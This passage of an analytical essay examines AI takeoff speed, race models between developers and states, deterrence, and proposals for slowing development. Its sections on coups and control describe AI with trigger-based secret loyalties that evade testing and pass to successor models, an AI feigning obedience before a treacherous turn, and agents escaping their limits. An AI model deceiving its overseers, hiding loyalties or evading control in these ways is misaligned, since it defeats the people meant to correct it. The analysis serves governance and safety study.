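- A few people could have exclusive access to the abilities that a coup requires.

*Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group to seize power* (Wiblin, 2025) describes three ways to seize power. Conspirators could take over an existing army that relies on AI, a private group could build its own AI-controlled armed force, or an elected leader could use AI to remove the checks on their power. The first two are less likely in a three-month takeoff, because most armies would still depend on human soldiers and a private group would need factories to build weapons. But an elected leader could start with persuasion, surveillance and legal work, which AI can do on existing computers.

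Secret loyalties are especially hard to rule out. Suppose an AI behaves normally unless a message contains a trigger that only one person knows, and the trigger appears in one random message in a billion. Testers who tried a million random messages would have about a one in a thousand chance of finding it. They would do better to examine how the developer trained the model, but they would need training data and records that the developer may keep private. If the AI helps to train its successors, it could pass the loyalty on to them.

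Chan and colleagues extend the argument beyond coups. Checks between states, companies and branches of government work only while nobody can vastly out-think and out-act the others. A state could turn a modest lead in military research or operations into a decisive one, for example in cyberspace. People with secret access to the best systems could use them to persuade key decision-makers. In the longer run, automating the state's main functions could reduce the number of people whose consent a ruler needs. Diffusion would help preserve these checks, but a hard takeoff allows little time for it.

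No AI-enabled coup has happened, so all of this is inferred from what AI might be able to do. Still, people asking who should develop AGI first tend to compare companies or countries, which is a weakness because the danger may come from a few people inside one of them.

### Who could check each developer

The table compares five possible first developers, assuming that each can control its system.

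| First developer | Who could check it | How | What could defeat the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private firm | government, board, staff, outside evaluators | subpoenas, audits, refusal to work, seizure of computers | nobody outside knows what the newest models can do |
| Democratic government | legislature, courts, press, voters | hearings, budgets, rulings, elections | official secrecy and slow procedures |
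| Authoritarian government | officials, army, foreign states | refusal to obey, threat of retaliation | AI replaces the people who could refuse |
| International project | member governments | mutual inspection, votes, shared control of computers | the host country seizes the computers |
| Small group inside any of these | colleagues, auditors, security staff | shared approval, activity records, tests for secret loyalties | the group controls the records and the tests |

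Many parties could oversee a private firm, but they depend mostly on information from the firm itself. ETV Bharat notes that AI companies have been the main source of information about the technology and its risks, and that the Trump administration has encouraged them to police themselves. METR could examine Anthropic because Anthropic invited it, and a company with something serious to hide would be less likely to invite an examination.

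On the other hand, a firm has no army or police. To rule by force, it would have to build an army, win one over or supply the AI that an army relies on. The last route is the most worrying, because the models a government bought for its armed forces might be secretly loyal to the firm's leaders.

A democratic government already has armed forces and legal authority, so it would need less help to turn superintelligence into power. It also has the strongest formal checks, but most of them are slow. The United States elects its House of Representatives every two years, so a three-month takeoff that began at a random time would have only about a one-in-eight chance of including a House election. Classifying the project would keep most legislators and journalists from finding out about it in time. A government that ran the project also could not oversee the developer independently, which would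 leave oversight to courts and legislators.

An authoritarian government has fewer formal checks to lose, but it still depends on officials, soldiers and security services, and it may fear retaliation from abroad. AI could end much of its dependence on people. Amadori and colleagues quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues that an AI-driven surveillance system might make a totalitarian regime unshakable. Such a regime could last much longer than earlier dictatorships, which is a strong reason to prefer a democratic first developer, but only if democratic checks survive the takeoff. Amadori and colleagues add that a state that wins the race may not be able to maintain its internal stability.

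An international project is the best protected of the five against a seizure of power by one country, because conspirators would have to deceive or win over people who answer to several governments. It is also the hardest to set up, as the rejection of the Baruch Plan for nuclear weapons suggests. Each member with access is another possible source of leaks, and a decision that needs every member's consent might take longer than the AI needs to produce its next generation. If one country housed all the computers, its government could expel the inspectors and continue alone.

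A small group could take over any of these projects and would then face the fewest checks. Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI projects enforce rules against misuse, audit their systems for secret loyalties and share their best systems with several outside parties. They want governments to set principles for their own use of AI, supervise the leading projects more closely and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers.

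Some of these measures suit a soft takeoff better than a hard one. A government cannot buy superintelligence from several suppliers if only one has it, and giving more people access makes theft easier. Requiring several people to approve important instructions, and storing the records where no single group can change them, would work even with a single project. These rules would also take the developer little time, so they are among the few checks that could be fast enough for a hard takeoff.

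### If nobody can control the system

If the third premise is false and developers cannot control a superintelligence, comparing their goals is pointless. A firm that wants to cure diseases, an elected government and a dictator would all get the same result from a system that ignored their instructions. The only difference that would matter is whether they were cautious enough not to build such a system before they knew how to control it.

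A hard takeoff adds to the already good reasons to take this possibility seriously. As AI takes over AI research, people lose the opportunity and the expertise to find and fix problems, according to Chan and colleagues. Developers might use AI to supervise AI, but nobody yet knows how to do this reliably, and recent generations of systems have become harder to oversee. An AI with aims of its own could also interfere with the training of its successors so that they share those aims.

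Even a small chance of failure in each generation could add up over many generations. If each generation has an independent 95 per cent chance of keeping to the developer's aims, and no later generation repairs an earlier failure, the chance that all of them do so is about 60 per cent after ten generations and 36 per cent after twenty. A soft takeoff might involve just as many generations, but people would have months or years to examine each one, rather than the days they might have in a hard takeoff.

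The Hugging Face incident is evidence that developers can temporarily lose control of present systems. The agents were far less capable than a superintelligence, yet OpenAI failed to keep them within their limits. Laboratories can learn from such failures, so the incident does not prove that stronger systems will be uncontrollable. Chan and colleagues also think that AI could speed up safety research, but to help in time, that research would have to move at least as fast as the work that makes AI more capable.

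Control may also depend on how capable the system is. A developer might be able to direct AGI but lose control at some higher level of capability. If it noticed the danger and stopped below that level, it would still have a powerful system that followed its instructions, so the developer's aims would matter. But an AI planning a treacherous turn would appear obedient at every level where people could test it, so a developer's confidence that it has control is weak evidence that it does.

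Even if the objection is right, who develops AGI first still matters somewhat, because some developers are more cautious than others. A cautious developer would have to notice warning signs, believe them and give up an enormous prize. It would be more likely to do so if someone else had the power to make it stop. Accountability and technical competence would therefore still matter, but a developer's political aims would matter only insofar as they affected its willingness to wait.

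The objection also changes the usual argument against one company stopping alone. Tom's Hardware reports Anthropic's view that such a halt would change which company leads but have no broader effect. A change of leader could alter who ends up with the power if the third premise holds. Otherwise, it matters only if the next developer is more or less careful than the one that stopped.

### Whether the winner dominates or everyone loses

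Amadori and colleagues contrast the dominance doctrine with an "extinction doctrine", whose supporters expect people to lose control of superintelligence and then either die out or permanently lose all power. The two camps largely agree about how fast AI will progress and how powerful it will become, but disagree about whether its operators can keep control of it.

The disagreement is easy to miss because one side often words its view in a way that assumes someone will control the AI. In a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, Leopold Aschenbrenner writes that "whoever controls superintelligence" may well have enough power to seize control from everyone who lacks it. Someone who expects extinction can accept that sentence and still deny that anyone will control superintelligence. thezvi, who thinks that very fast self-improvement would probably kill everyone, does not dispute that superintelligence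 would be powerful, but he expects the AI itself to hold that power.

For this reason, METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed supports neither side. People can read it as a reason to make sure the right developer wins, if they expect the winner to dominate, or to stop all developers, if they expect everyone to lose. Evidence about whether developers can control AI would be more useful, such as whether they can find aims they have deliberately hidden in a test model, or whether an AI keeps to its limits when it could exceed them unobserved.

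A third group rejects an earlier step in the argument. Supporters of what Amadori and colleagues call the "replacement doctrine" expect AI to take over much human work, but they do not expect it to cause human extinction or give anyone the means to defeat all others. They may still worry about concentrated wealth and mass manipulation, but they do not expect a single date after which the first developer's choices bind everyone.

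For the many people who are unsure whether AGI can be controlled, the importance of a developer's aims depends on how likely control is. In an invented example, losing control scores 0, a controlled outcome under a developer with mediocre aims scores 60, and one under a developer with good aims scores 100. If the chance of control is 90 per cent, replacing the mediocre developer with the good one raises the expected score by 36 points. If the chance is 10 per cent, the same change adds only 4 points. Extra care that raises the mediocre developer's chance of control by ten percentage points adds 6 points in either case. With these scores, better aims are worth more than the extra care whenever the chance of control is above 15 per cent.

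The result changes if a developer's aims are bad enough. A permanent tyranny might score below 0, and then the developer's better control of its AI would lower the expected score. Someone who feared such a developer more than extinction would have reason to hope it failed to control the AI, and stronger reason to prevent it from building one.

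## What developers and states do when they expect a single winner

Developers and governments have to decide how fast to develop AGI before they know how long a takeoff will last. If they expect a hard takeoff with one permanent winner, coming second can look almost as bad as a catastrophe. That expectation can lead them to cut precautions even if the takeoff turns out to be soft.

### Trading safety for speed

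Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model a race between teams to build the first AI, which they assume will be very powerful. The race works as follows:

1. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ.
2. Each team chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
3. The team with the highest c − s builds its AI first.
4. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

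A team scores 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI succeeds, where e is the enmity between teams. When e is 0, a team does not care who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The model leaves out takeoff speed, but expectations about the takeoff would affect e. A developer that expects the winner to dominate everyone would have a much higher e than one that expects to catch up within months.

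Suppose there are two teams, µ and e are both 1, and neither team knows its own capability or the other's. If both choose the same safety level, s, each wins half the time. A team that lowers its safety level by 0.01 raises its chance of winning by about one percentage point. Winning instead of losing is worth s to it, so it gains about 0.01s. It also adds one percentage point to the risk of disaster in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, which is a loss of 0.005. At a safety level of 0.8 the gain is 0.008, so the team benefits from cutting safety. The teams stop at 0.5, where the gain equals the loss and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. With n teams, the same reasoning gives s = µ/(en), up to a maximum of 1.

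If the teams know each other's capabilities, the more capable team always wins, but its safety level depends on how far behind the other team is. Suppose the capabilities are 0.8 and 0.5. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.6, the follower could win with a level just below 0.3. With e at 1, the follower would prefer winning with a 30 per cent chance of avoiding disaster to letting its rival win. The leader therefore has to cut its own safety level to 0.3, which leaves a 70 per cent chance of disaster. At that level, the follower could not win even if it took no precautions.

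In a third version, each team knows only its own capability, and weaker teams compensate by taking more risk. The table shows the chance of disaster, calculated with the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues.

| Teams | Enmity e | µ | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
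| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Teams take fewer risks when they are less hostile to each other and when skill counts for more than skipping precautions (a higher µ). In every row, risk is lowest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals', because they cannot react to being weak or to having a rival close behind.

Extra teams usually increase the danger. The one exception is when each team knows only its own capability and µ is high. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and adding teams makes a weak winner less likely. With e at 0.5 and µ at 5, the chance of disaster is 3 per cent for two teams and 1.3 per cent for five.

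A little evidence suggests that teams' position in a race affects how much risk they take, even though real teams do not calculate an equilibrium. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) links players' unsafe choices to their position, their opponent's behaviour and the momentum from the first round. These results come from exploratory analyses of short, simplified races. The players also risked only their own losses, whereas an AI disaster would harm people outside the race.

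### Why a shorter takeoff can mean a faster race

Takeoff speed could also affect a race in ways other than through enmity. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a takeoff that begins with AI able to automate machine-learning engineering and ends with AI better than human scientists in every field. Each of three laboratories chooses a fixed share of its computing power, up to 95 per cent, to devote to capabilities research. Safety research gets 5 per cent, and customers get the rest.

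The laboratories compete for a commercial prize. Each month of head start multiplies a laboratory's odds against a rival by about 1.08, so a laboratory a year ahead of two equally advanced rivals wins 55 per cent of the time. A catastrophe at any of the three destroys what all of them have at stake, but each takes into account only a third of the danger that its own speed adds.

The assumptions in the main case are that the laboratories use half their computing power for research, the takeoff lasts 18 months, and the chance of catastrophe is 75 per cent. Four of the model's inputs, including the 18 months and the 75 per cent, come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. If the laboratories all followed a rule that maximised their joint payoff, the research share would fall to 0.06 per cent, the takeoff would last 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would be 6 per cent.

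Gan then changes the length of the takeoff while holding the market's reward for a head start fixed.

| Length of takeoff at a 50% research share | Research share when laboratories race | Actual length of the race | Chance of catastrophe, racing | Chance of catastrophe, common rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 months | 95% | 7 months | 77% | 9.8% |
| 12 months | 95% | 9.4 months | 79% | 7.9% |
| 18 months | 50% | 18 months | 75% | 5.8% |
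| 24 months | 37% | 26 months | 70% | 4.8% |
| 36 months | 33% | 39.2 months | 66% | 3.8% |

The laboratories race as fast as the model allows in the two hard takeoffs and much more slowly in the three-year one, because a month of delay removes less danger in a hard takeoff. Delay gives safety researchers more time to learn, which makes every later stage less dangerous, but it also means another month of running dangerous systems. That extra month is riskier in a hard takeoff because the model spreads the same total danger over less time.

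Total hazard is the sum of the monthly rates of catastrophe. At a 50 per cent research share, each month of delay lowers total hazard by about 11 percentage points through extra learning, in both the 9-month and the 18-month takeoff. The extra exposure raises it by 6.4 points in the 9-month takeoff and 2.6 points in the 18-month one, so the net reduction per month of delay is about 4.6 points in the shorter takeoff and 8.3 points in the longer one.

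A racing laboratory accepts another month of delay only if it removes at least

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

N is the number of laboratories, r is the monthly rate at which they discount the future, κ is how strongly a head start affects the odds, and π is the prize's share of everything at stake. With three laboratories, r at 0.25 per cent, κ at 0.075 and π at 0.5, the threshold is about 8.3 per cent a month. Delay is worth less than that in the 9-month takeoff, so the laboratories speed up. In the 36-month takeoff, delay removes 10.4 points a month at a 50 per cent share, so they slow down until it removes only 8.3.

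This result probably understates how strongly a hard takeoff encourages racing, because a month's lead may have more effect on who wins when progress is very fast. That would raise κ, and doubling κ is enough to push the laboratories to the 95 per cent limit even in the 18-month case. But a laboratory at the limit has no computing power left for customers, and the model does not include the lost revenue. Companies that need revenue to pay for their computers would probably stop well below the limit.

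The chance of catastrophe changes much less with takeoff length than the research share does. Racing is very dangerous at every takeoff length in the table, and a common rule would reduce the danger far more than a longer takeoff would.

### The argument for racing

Supporters of racing can accept that speed is dangerous and still think that losing would be worse. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reconstruct their argument from four assumptions:

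1. Someone can build AGI soon.
2. Whoever controls it alone gains a decisive strategic advantage.
3. A country's security depends on who gets that advantage.
4. A rival is already racing or probably will.

Supporters add that safe AGI could cure diseases and make people much richer, and that delay would postpone these benefits. They also argue that slowing down would not help safety much, since researchers need advanced models to study and could use them as assistants.

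This reasoning already affects policy. Abiri describes how supporters of a proposed ten-year moratorium on American states' AI laws warned that the country would otherwise lose the race to China. The moratorium passed the House of Representatives in May 2025 but did not become law. A congressional commission had recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI first. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Politicians who talk this way may be thinking of exports or ordinary military power rather than a hard takeoff, but a race for market share can lead to the same cuts in oversight.

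In their 2025 reply to this argument, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum model the choice as a game between two countries. They revise one country's payoffs twice, first to account for the risks of racing and then for doubts about a decisive advantage.

| | Neither races | It races alone | Both race | Only the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argument for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| After counting the risks | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
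| After doubting a decisive advantage | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The first row is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. The payoff is lower in the second row partly because racing leaves safety researchers less time. If racing doubles the speed of development, they get half as long to study each generation of models before the next replaces it. Tests for dangerous abilities are also much less useful to a developer that can't risk stopping when a model fails them.

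Other risks would remain even if developers solved the technical safety problem. A country might use obedient AGI to dominate others, a rival might start a war to prevent this, or people might gradually hand over so much work to AI that they lose control of their institutions. Laws, treaties and public debate can help with these risks, but they take more time than a race allows.

In the last row, racing while the rival holds back is no better than mutual restraint. But racing is still never worse than restraint, and it is better if the rival races, so this does not by itself show that a country should hold back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum therefore also need their claim that restraint makes the rival less likely to race.

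The payoffs are only rough rankings, but we can take them literally to estimate how large this effect has to be. Suppose China is certain to race if the United States does, which gives the United States a payoff of 1. If the United States holds back and China races with probability p, the United States can expect 3(1 − p), which is more than 1 only if p is below two-thirds.

Some evidence suggests that restraint could have this effect. In 2025, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued that no race to AGI was yet under way, because governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between countries, and many developers released their models' weights. Rendall and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that China did not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If they are right, an American race could provoke the Chinese effort it was meant to beat.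 But China's intentions are hard to observe, and both countries could change course quickly if they came to expect a hard takeoff.

The case against racing is much stronger for someone who thinks both countries would probably lose control of superintelligence. If a mutual race ends in extinction, it is worse for a country than letting its rival win, so the country should hold back even if the rival is certain to race. The choice between developers also depends heavily on how likely people think it is that anyone can control the result.

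Expectations can also decide the outcome even when developers agree about the danger. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. When the danger is low, they race. At intermediate levels of danger, both racing and holding back are stable, because each firm's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Racing remains a possible outcome even if safety research advances almost as fast as the firms can develop AI.

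### Threatening to sabotage the leader

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose a way for states to prevent a single winner without joining the race. They call it mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They argue that no state would try to build superintelligence if it expected its rivals to stop it, first by covert sabotage or cyberattack and, as a last resort, by bombing its data centres.

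According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, the proposal depends on governments believing that superintelligence would be extremely dangerous or decisive, and that their rivals believe this strongly enough to attack. A government that did not understand the threat might keep developing AI until it was attacked. The threat also has to remain practical. If developers used AI to fix flaws in their software and guard against spies, their rivals might be left with only missiles, which could start a nuclear war.

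The rivals also have to notice the project, judge what it is doing and act before the takeoff ends. A takeoff that needed more chips would give them time, because they could see the factories being built. A software explosion would run on existing chips, and satellite images would not show whether those chips were serving customers or running automated researchers.

Someone with inside access might see the change, but METR needed 11 weeks to assess the acceleration at Anthropic, even with the company's help. A rival that waited for unmistakable evidence might also have too little time to act on it. In the earlier example with an exponent of 1.5, AI reached four times its starting level after one year and 10,000 times its starting level less than a year after that.

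States could set an earlier limit, such as a ban on letting AI run AI research without human involvement. But AI already writes much of the code at leading companies, and the shift from assistant to researcher is gradual. An early limit could lead to attacks on ordinary commercial work, while a late one might not stop a takeoff in time. A rival might also attack by mistake if it believed that a data centre was being used for a secret project.

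Deterrence would therefore work best in a takeoff that needed years of building, which is also where it would be least urgent. A state with good spies could still stop a hard takeoff by disabling the computers. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect deterrence to slow progress rather than stop it permanently, because better algorithms and chips will eventually let developers continue without huge data centres. They are also unsure whether deterrence would carry a higher risk of nuclear escalation than a race would.

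### Promises to slow down or step aside

OpenAI promised in its 2018 charter to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. This would reduce the number of competitors, as would the mergers that Armstrong and colleagues recommend. In Gan's model, having two competing laboratories instead of three lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 53 per cent.

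The promise is a weak restraint because OpenAI itself would judge whether the rival was close enough and careful enough. It would be most tempted to decide against the rival when being first seemed most valuable. To keep such a promise, a developer that expected a hard takeoff would also have to accept that its rival might gain enormous power over it.

A laboratory that slows down alone reduces the risk a little but gives up most of its chance of winning. If one of Gan's three laboratories cuts its research share to 0.06 per cent, the other two cut theirs only from 50 to 35 per cent. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent, about a quarter of the reduction the same limit would achieve if it applied to all three.

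Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a slower pace in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The news agency ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) reports that Amodei proposed three steps: outside evaluators inside the laboratories, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first step unilaterally. Altman agreed that the industry needed to "pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would match that commitment. Musk posted that "Dario is right".

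Neither company's commitment limited its speed. Working with outside evaluators reduces a laboratory's lead relatively little, whereas slowing down could eliminate it, so under the race models we would expect companies to promise outside evaluation before they promise to slow down. Evaluators could still be useful later, because companies are more likely to keep an agreement on pace if someone can check whether rivals are complying.

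Other replies were less favourable. *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (ETV Bharat, 2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg implied the industry as a whole did not need to slow down, although Meta had delayed one of its own models. Rendall and colleagues cite a *New York Times* article of 14 September in which Trump said that reining in AI required only a smart president. He also insisted that the United States was leading China and would stay ahead.

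On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee at each company. The accord is voluntary, has no penalties and sets no limit on speed, so Gan concludes that it will not slow the race.

The audits could still make development safer. In Gan's model, raising the safety share from 5 to 25 per cent at every laboratory lowers the chance of catastrophe to about 54 per cent, even though the laboratories put more of their computing power into research. Also adding a common rule on speed lowers the chance to about 4 per cent.

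There is more support for letting governments set the pace. In an August 2026 interview with Lawfare, Kokotajlo describes a petition in which 1,000 employees of AI companies said that governments should be able to slow AI development and coordinate this internationally. He says OpenAI and Anthropic more or less endorsed it. Government action is easier for a company to support than slowing down alone, because a government could make the company's competitors slow down too.

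### AI 2040 and total research transparency

*AI 2040: Plan A* (2026), by Kokotajlo, Greenblatt and four others, describes what such an agreement might look like. Unlike *AI 2027*, it is a recommendation, not a prediction of what governments will do. In its scenario, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 if development continued at full speed, but an agreement between the United States and China delays it until 2040.

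The agreement would ban rapid intelligence explosions driven by automated research, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. It would also require total research transparency, so each side could see all of the other's AI research. *total research transparency would be nice* calls this the main way the two sides would decide what to regulate.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes a plan in which inspectors would check computers as well as research. The United States and China could audit each other's use of chips at certain sites, and auditors in the factories would make sure that new chips went there. The United States could then be confident that it could inspect at least 98.5 per cent of China's chips, and China would have similar access to American chips.

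This seems to contradict the finding of Armstrong and colleagues that teams take more risks when they know more about each other. But the teams in that model cannot make binding agreements or use each other's discoveries, so they can only use the information to adjust their precautions. Under *AI 2040*, the same information would help each side detect cheating. Gan notes that in Fudenberg and Koh's model, hidden capabilities make it harder for firms to keep to a slower pace.

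Sharing research also reduces the reward for speed. In Gan's model, laboratories that immediately publish every discovery about capabilities slow down to the pace of the common rule, because none can get ahead of the others to win a prize. In practice, sharing would work less well if companies delayed publication or kept some research private. Anthropic's redactions of METR's report suggest that companies would strongly resist disclosing their methods.

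Politics may be a larger obstacle. In the scenario, nothing seriously changes the situation until the United States and China reach a deal, and Kokotajlo told Lawfare that this was possibly a mistake. He now thinks serious domestic regulation is easier to achieve than a deal with China, and would make one more likely. He also expects superintelligence before 2030 if nobody slows down, which would leave less time to negotiate than the scenario allows.

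Even a working agreement would leave some room for a secret project. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI could run 20 million automated researchers with an expert-level system. A country with that capacity could run 300,000 of them in secret on 1.5 per cent of its chips. They would start with the best methods available, because both countries would have shared their research. If auditors discovered the project early, the other country could restart its own research with far more computers than the secret project had. If they discovered it only after a software explosion had begun, the other country might restart too late for its extra computers to matter.

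## A soft takeoff that turns hard

A takeoff can be soft for most of its course and hard at the end. In this scenario, several developers make gradual progress for years and build similar systems. Then AI takes over most AI research, and the remaining progress to superintelligence takes months. Someone who expects this can accept both the main argument for gradual progress and the main argument for an explosion.

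### How a steady approach can end abruptly

Christiano's argument and the feedback argument can both be right, because they apply to different periods. Christiano argues that a slightly worse version of any AI comes first, which describes the approach to AGI. The feedback argument is about the last stage, when AI does so much of the research that better AI directly speeds up research.

A simple model shows how a soft takeoff could turn hard. Suppose AI does a fraction f of research work instantly, and people do the rest at the same speed as before. Research then goes 1/(1 − f) times as fast as it would without AI. Suppose also that f rises by 25 percentage points a year.

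| Share of research that AI does | Time taken | Progress, in years at the old pace | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 25% | 12 months | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 25 to 50% | 12 months | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 50 to 75% | 12 months | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| 75 to 95% | 9.6 months | 6.4 | 8 |
| 95 to 99% | 1.9 months | 6.4 | 40 |

The automated share of the work rises at a constant rate, but the last two months bring as much progress as the ten months before them. Progress accelerates sharply because the work that still needs people shrinks towards zero, not because anyone makes a sudden discovery.

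The model assumes that the last tasks are as easy to hand over as the first, but they are probably harder. If handing over the final 5 per cent took two years, the end would be much less abrupt. But faster research should also help developers automate the remaining tasks sooner, which the model leaves out.

### Rice's notes

Issa Rice describes a takeoff that starts soft and turns hard in Issawiki's *Soft-hard takeoff*. In this scenario, progress looks soft until AI has somewhat less general intelligence than people, then AI passes some threshold and the takeoff becomes hard. Rice found little discussion of anything similar, but collected several remarks that come close.

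The technologist Eric Drexler finds it extremely implausible that high-level AI will arrive before weaker AI that a clever, well-funded group could use to decisive effect. If there is a "fast takeoff", he expects it to begin in a world already far into a slow one. Owen Cotton-Barratt similarly expects that the first AIs able to change the course of history will reason well only within certain domains. If they are right, a developer with the best AI for cyberattacks, for example, could become dangerously powerful before anyone has AGI.

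In his 2019 essay on soft takeoff, Kokotajlo noted that his model of projects hoarding ideas left out the intelligence explosion, and that including it would make the leader's gap grow even faster. An author whom Rice does not name describes continuous takeoff as a claim about the time before a fast takeoff is supposed to start, which would make it compatible with a fast takeoff afterwards.

Rice therefore wants to separate the shape of progress before takeoff from the speed of takeoff, and doubts that Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree about the speed. Christiano's 2018 essay partly supports this reading. In a line that Yudkowsky quotes in their 2021 exchange, Christiano writes that the main disagreement is not about what happens once superintelligence exists. But they do disagree about progress before takeoff, since Yudkowsky expected world output to stay on its usual path until almost the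 end. If a soft takeoff turned hard, Christiano would be right about the earlier progress, but much of what Yudkowsky feared would still happen.

Rice also checks the idea against Christiano's list of reasons why takeoff speed matters. A soft takeoff that turns hard would still let people see in advance that AI will transform the world, and would still give policymakers time to respond. Time to experiment with safety may be less useful, because methods that work on the weaker systems could fail on AGI.

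Rice thinks the first developer still gains a massive advantage. Christiano had argued that in a soft takeoff others would have AGI nearly as good, so a developer that used its own in a very restricted way could not achieve anything decisive. Rice answers that AGI could be much better than the narrow systems before it. That would help the leader only while its rivals had nothing better than narrow systems, and how long that lasted would depend on how far behind they were.

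### Christiano's lectures of November 2026

Christiano, the best-known defender of gradual takeoff, now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. From 9 to 11 November 2026 he gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, speaking for himself, not OpenAI. According to the summary he and Wiblin published with the lecture text, he thinks much faster gains are likely within a year or two, as AI begins to automate AI research the way it has already automated mathematics. He also sees a high risk that AI will take control from people within three years.

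His second lecture was about speed. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports that he cited a Center for AI Safety test of freelance jobs that take about ten hours. A year earlier, AI did fewer than 2 per cent of them acceptably, and it now does around 40 per cent. He also said that AI had advanced mathematics more in October than in the previous decade.

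BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports that this led the board member to ask what would happen if machine learning went the same way. He considers mathematics and machine learning alike in many ways, although machine learning is "messier" and depends more on computing power. It also attracts far more money and attention, because automating AI research is a major goal of the companies. The comparison is suggestive at best, because a mathematician can check a proof without running anything, whereas a researcher usually has to train a model to find out whether a training method works.

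Two months before the lecture, Christiano put the chance of sustained acceleration at 50 per cent. By the time he gave it, he had raised his estimate to about two-thirds, based on data in which he had little confidence. In an interview published a few days later, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that there was perhaps a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers did not slow down. According to thezvi's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, he changed his mind because of how well AI now does research in mathematics and computer science, and because METR found that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed.

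He describes these as personal judgements, and they can change quickly. In September he gave a 4 per cent chance of a catastrophic loss of control within a year. By mid-November he thought the risk of a takeover in the next year was closer to 10 per cent than to 1 per cent.

Christiano's new forecast mostly follows from his 2018 view, which was compatible with a fast last stage. He also predicted then that AI would noticeably speed up research before it could do all of it, which fits METR's findings. thezvi comments that, apart from the timing, Christiano could have described much the same world in 2016. Christiano also names timing as his clearest error, since AI has advanced far faster than he anticipated.

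His 2018 prediction about economic growth is harder to defend. Suppose superintelligence arrives in November 2027 and world output doubles over the following year. For the takeoff to count as "slow" by his definition, output would have to double between November 2023 and November 2027. If it grew by 3 per cent in each of the first three years, it would have to grow by 83 per cent in the fourth. So this would be a fast takeoff, to which he had given about a one in three chance. AI would have progressed gradually in the laboratories without the years of obvious economic growth that he expected.

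### Fast inside the laboratory, slow outside

The economy might also respond slowly after superintelligence arrives. Sarma and colleagues treat capability, deployment and the transformation of society as three separate stages, and a hard takeoff in capability could be followed by a soft one in the other two. October's progress in mathematics may be a small example. If Christiano is right, the field advanced by a decade in a month, but new theorems take much longer to affect what factories produce.

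Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University made a related argument in a July 2026 lecture to machine-learning researchers, AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026). He takes recursive self-improvement seriously but denies that any milestone inside a company could suddenly put everyone out of work, because putting AI to practical use depends on much more than its capability. His argument is strong for employment but weaker for power, since someone who wants to break into computer networks does not need customers to adopt anything.

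Outsiders would see released models, test scores, prices, revenue and data centre construction, some of which could mislead them. Patel asked Christiano why revenue growth was slowing if AI progress had doubled in speed. In a future final phase, a developer might move chips from serving customers to research, so outsiders would see its sales stall.

People outside the company would not see its newest models, how much of its research AI was doing, or how it divided its chips. If the company normally released a model every three months, a three-month final phase of the takeoff could fit between two releases without anyone outside noticing a delay.

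A company sometimes has other reasons to disclose more. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* reports that Anthropic told investors in a filing for its planned share sale that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. The disclosure came a few days before METR published its findings. The statement is useful as a warning, but too vague for a regulator to act on.

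Sarma and colleagues think that outsiders who infer automation from indirect signs will do far worse than laboratories that monitor it themselves. They also think annual assessments are too slow for short timelines. An annual report has only a one in four chance of coming out during a three-month final phase. They suggest rethinking longer timelines if, for example, AI substantially automates more than half of AI research. In the simple model above, AI reaches that point nearly 22 months before it does 95 per cent of the work. If the share rose four times as fast, the warning would be about five months.

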